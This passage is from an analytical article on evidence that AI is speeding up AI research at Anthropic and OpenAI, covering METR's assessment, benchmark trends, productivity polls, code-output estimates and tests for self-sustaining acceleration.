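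The redacted evidence would not necessarily settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and members of the team still disagreed after seeing it. The team may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, if AECI relies too heavily on tasks with checkable answers, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may have underestimated the acceleration if recent increases in some growth rates continue, or if AECI misses part of the models' practical value.

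Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A shift towards capabilities could have sped up development without any help from AI, and that explanation is harder to rule out without the check. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

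### Public models and unreleased ones

The public record shows no recent doubling in the rate of AI progress. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best ECI score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the rate since progress sped up in 2024.

Part of the difference arises because the best public score belongs to whichever developer is ahead, whereas METR's main estimate follows a single company. Suppose Anthropic starts 10 points behind the leader and improves by 28 points a year while the leader improves by 15. Anthropic needs about nine months to catch up, and the best public score shows no change in pace until then. METR obtained a lower figure when it used all developers' models, which is consistent with this effect.

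The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the report its developer published with the model) had put the acceleration at 1.7. Another reason METR's estimate was higher is that it added unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three such models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. thezvi argues that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

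Secrecy alone does not make progress look slower, however. If every model comes out four months after training, the public sees the same rate of progress, four months late. Progress looks slower only while the delay is growing. If the delay grows from nothing to four months over a year, the public sees eight months of progress in twelve, and a 1.9-fold internal acceleration looks like 1.3-fold. Such delays do occur. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. The delay can't grow forever, so a lasting acceleration at Anthropic should eventually appear in its public models.

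This argument had already begun in the spring with Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the model's abilities. In an internal survey, only one of 18 researchers thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Todd also noted that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on the public ECI, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic data. If so, they differ because people drew the trend differently, and neither is an independent check on the other.

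Anthropic's published estimates rose during the year. In April it wrote that AI's effect was "well short" of a sustained doubling of its overall pace. According to Benzinga (2026), its August risk report said that research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic added that it was less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvement. In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Some of these figures estimate what AI contributed and others compare slopes before and after a date, so they do not all measure the same quantity.

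The August claim was less certain than it looked. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that an overall figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

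The difference mattered because Anthropic had committed itself to stronger security and monitoring once AI let it make two years of progress in one. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

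### What staff and code counts can show

The largest estimates of AI's effect come from the people who use it. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size, framing and calibration.

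People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust polls that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

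The meaning of "four times as productive", the figure Anthropic's staff gave for Mythos Preview, is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which AI gives a fourfold gain if the company would do just as well without AI but with employees who could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely. A programmer who finishes four times as many coding tasks has gained less than fourfold by this definition if coding is only part of the job, or if many of the extra tasks were hardly worth doing.

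Anthropic's records of its code don't depend on anyone's memory, but they measure something narrower. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That share alone doesn't show how much faster the company produces code. An 80% share would mean five times as much code in total if engineers still wrote as much by hand as before, but no increase if Claude only wrote code that engineers would otherwise have written themselves.

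In September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If that 26% had been staff time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead. Todd extrapolated the company's figures and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. The forecast relies on only six months of data and assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over.

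### Kwa's inference from eight times as much code

Anthropic also reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out how much research the extra code could represent. He gave his conclusion as a personal opinion, and some colleagues disagreed with it.

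Let β be the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, and M the rise in code output. If AI helps with nothing except code, a standard economic formula gives the gain in a researcher's total output, U:

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median of the answers people gave him. The formula assumes that the value of extra code falls at a particular rate as researchers write more of it. This may be wrong, but the result hardly changes under other assumptions. If code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers move their time to those tasks. Producing eight times as much code in the remaining time then takes a coding speed-up of about 23-fold, and total output still rises 2.75-fold. If code can largely replace other work, researchers spend most of their day on coding. A 4.8-fold speed-up is then enough, and output rises 2.91-fold.

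The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by that factor cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI speeding up important code less than trivial code, Kwa got a gain of between 1.84-fold and 2.08-fold. Researchers may also write code with little value, such as a web page for viewing results they used to read in a file, or write more than they need because coding has become fun. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5-fold, and thought AI's help with tasks other than coding could push it higher.

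Research also depends on computing power, so Kwa assumed, at the suggestion of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, that research speed rises with labour to the power 0.55. A 2.83-fold increase in labour would then make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling research speed would take about a 3.5-fold increase. Kwa also gives code figures for the two previous quarters, so we can use the same formulas to estimate how the effect grew.

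| Quarter | Code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | Implied gain in researcher output | Implied speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

These figures fit METR's account of the timing. At the end of 2025, AI coding could explain only a small part of a doubling, so something else must have helped to start it. By the middle of 2026, AI coding could explain most of a doubling.

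The match in size is less secure, because research on algorithms is responsible for only part of the progress that AECI measures. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it added about 0.7. That is close to the 0.8 implied by a research speed of 1.8, but the two are comparable only if algorithms account for all the progress. If they account for 45%, as assumed earlier, AI would have had to make that research about 2.6 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, this requires a nearly sixfold gain in labour, which is more than twice Kwa's estimate for the spring and half of what the staff reported in October. Claude's help may have grown quickly over the summer, or AECI may exaggerate the acceleration. The published evidence is not precise enough to show which.

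### OpenAI's measures of its own research

OpenAI has published several measures of how its researchers use AI agents, but no comparable estimate of how much faster its models improve. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour at OpenAI's research organisation. In June, they were still doing less work than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

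These measure effort, and an agent can work all day on something that fails. The number of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August, is closer to a measure of output. But OpenAI's computing power also grew over the same period, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

OpenAI's agents were more limited on real research tasks. Besides the 15-minute limit for 80% success that Naam pointed out, more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed a person to step in, and the agents still did little high-level planning. A researcher can get a lot of work out of these agents by running several at once and correcting them. METR found the same pattern at Anthropic, where AI sped up research mainly as an assistant. Human attention therefore still limits the pace, and neither company's figures show a process that could continue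 without people.

### A higher speed or a rising one

For AI to keep accelerating its own development, each improvement in AI has to speed up research further. A single doubling in the speed of progress is not enough. If a new AI tool made research twice as fast and then never improved, progress would continue at twice the old speed without accelerating again, and it might slow down as ideas got harder to find. Anthropic also kept adding chips throughout the period, so growth in AI's contribution could have depended partly on the added chips as well as on AI's own improvements.

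METR's main result is a steeper line since October 2025, which either process could produce at first. In this example, progress has sped up from 15 points a year to 28.5, or 1.9 times the old speed. The table shows the points gained from now on if the speed falls steadily back to 15 points a year over the next year, stays at 28.5, or doubles with every further 28.5 points gained.

| Months from now | Speed falls back | Speed stays the same | Speed keeps rising |
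|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 17.6 | 21.4 | 30.2 |
| 12 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 48.6 |

After three months, all three cases are within about one point of each other. After a year, the rising case is 20 points ahead of the steady one, which would be hard to miss even with noisy benchmarks. The test requires several new models and benchmarks on which they do not already score near the maximum. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could hide an acceleration.

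Epoch AI has run a test of this kind on public data. It fitted several curves to past scores, including a straight line and a hyperbolic curve, and checked how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. On the three measures that showed acceleration, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. A hyperbolic curve, the usual sign of runaway feedback, did worse. Repeating the test with the models of 2027 would show whether the trend has changed again. But a gradual bend in the trend is weaker evidence than a sudden change of speed, because it can disappear when capability is measured on another scale.

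Outsiders would therefore also need to know what went into the progress. Self-sustaining acceleration would be more likely if algorithms kept improving faster while staff numbers and computing power grew no faster than before, and more likely still if each new model sped up research more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15% rise in research productivity for each ECI point. Even doubtful self-reports, such as those in the October polls at Anthropic, could help test this, because a constant exaggeration cancels out when one poll is divided by another. If the two models in those polls were eight points apart, a doubling of the reported gain works out to 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken a tripling. The eight-point gap is an assumption, because the unreleased models' scores are not public.

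METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would become a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Two decisions by Anthropic will make its progress over the next year harder to interpret. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify either step. If Anthropic does carry them out, its progress could slow in 2027 even if AI were speeding up research more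 than before.

More frequent public data would help to separate these effects. OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models, a measure of how well they predict text, has improved over time. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI asked other companies to do the same and proposed this as a way to pace development. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first phase of training, so AI could speed up the later phases without changing it. But publishing it would let outsiders compare how quickly pretraining improves at several laboratories without waiting for each to release its best model.
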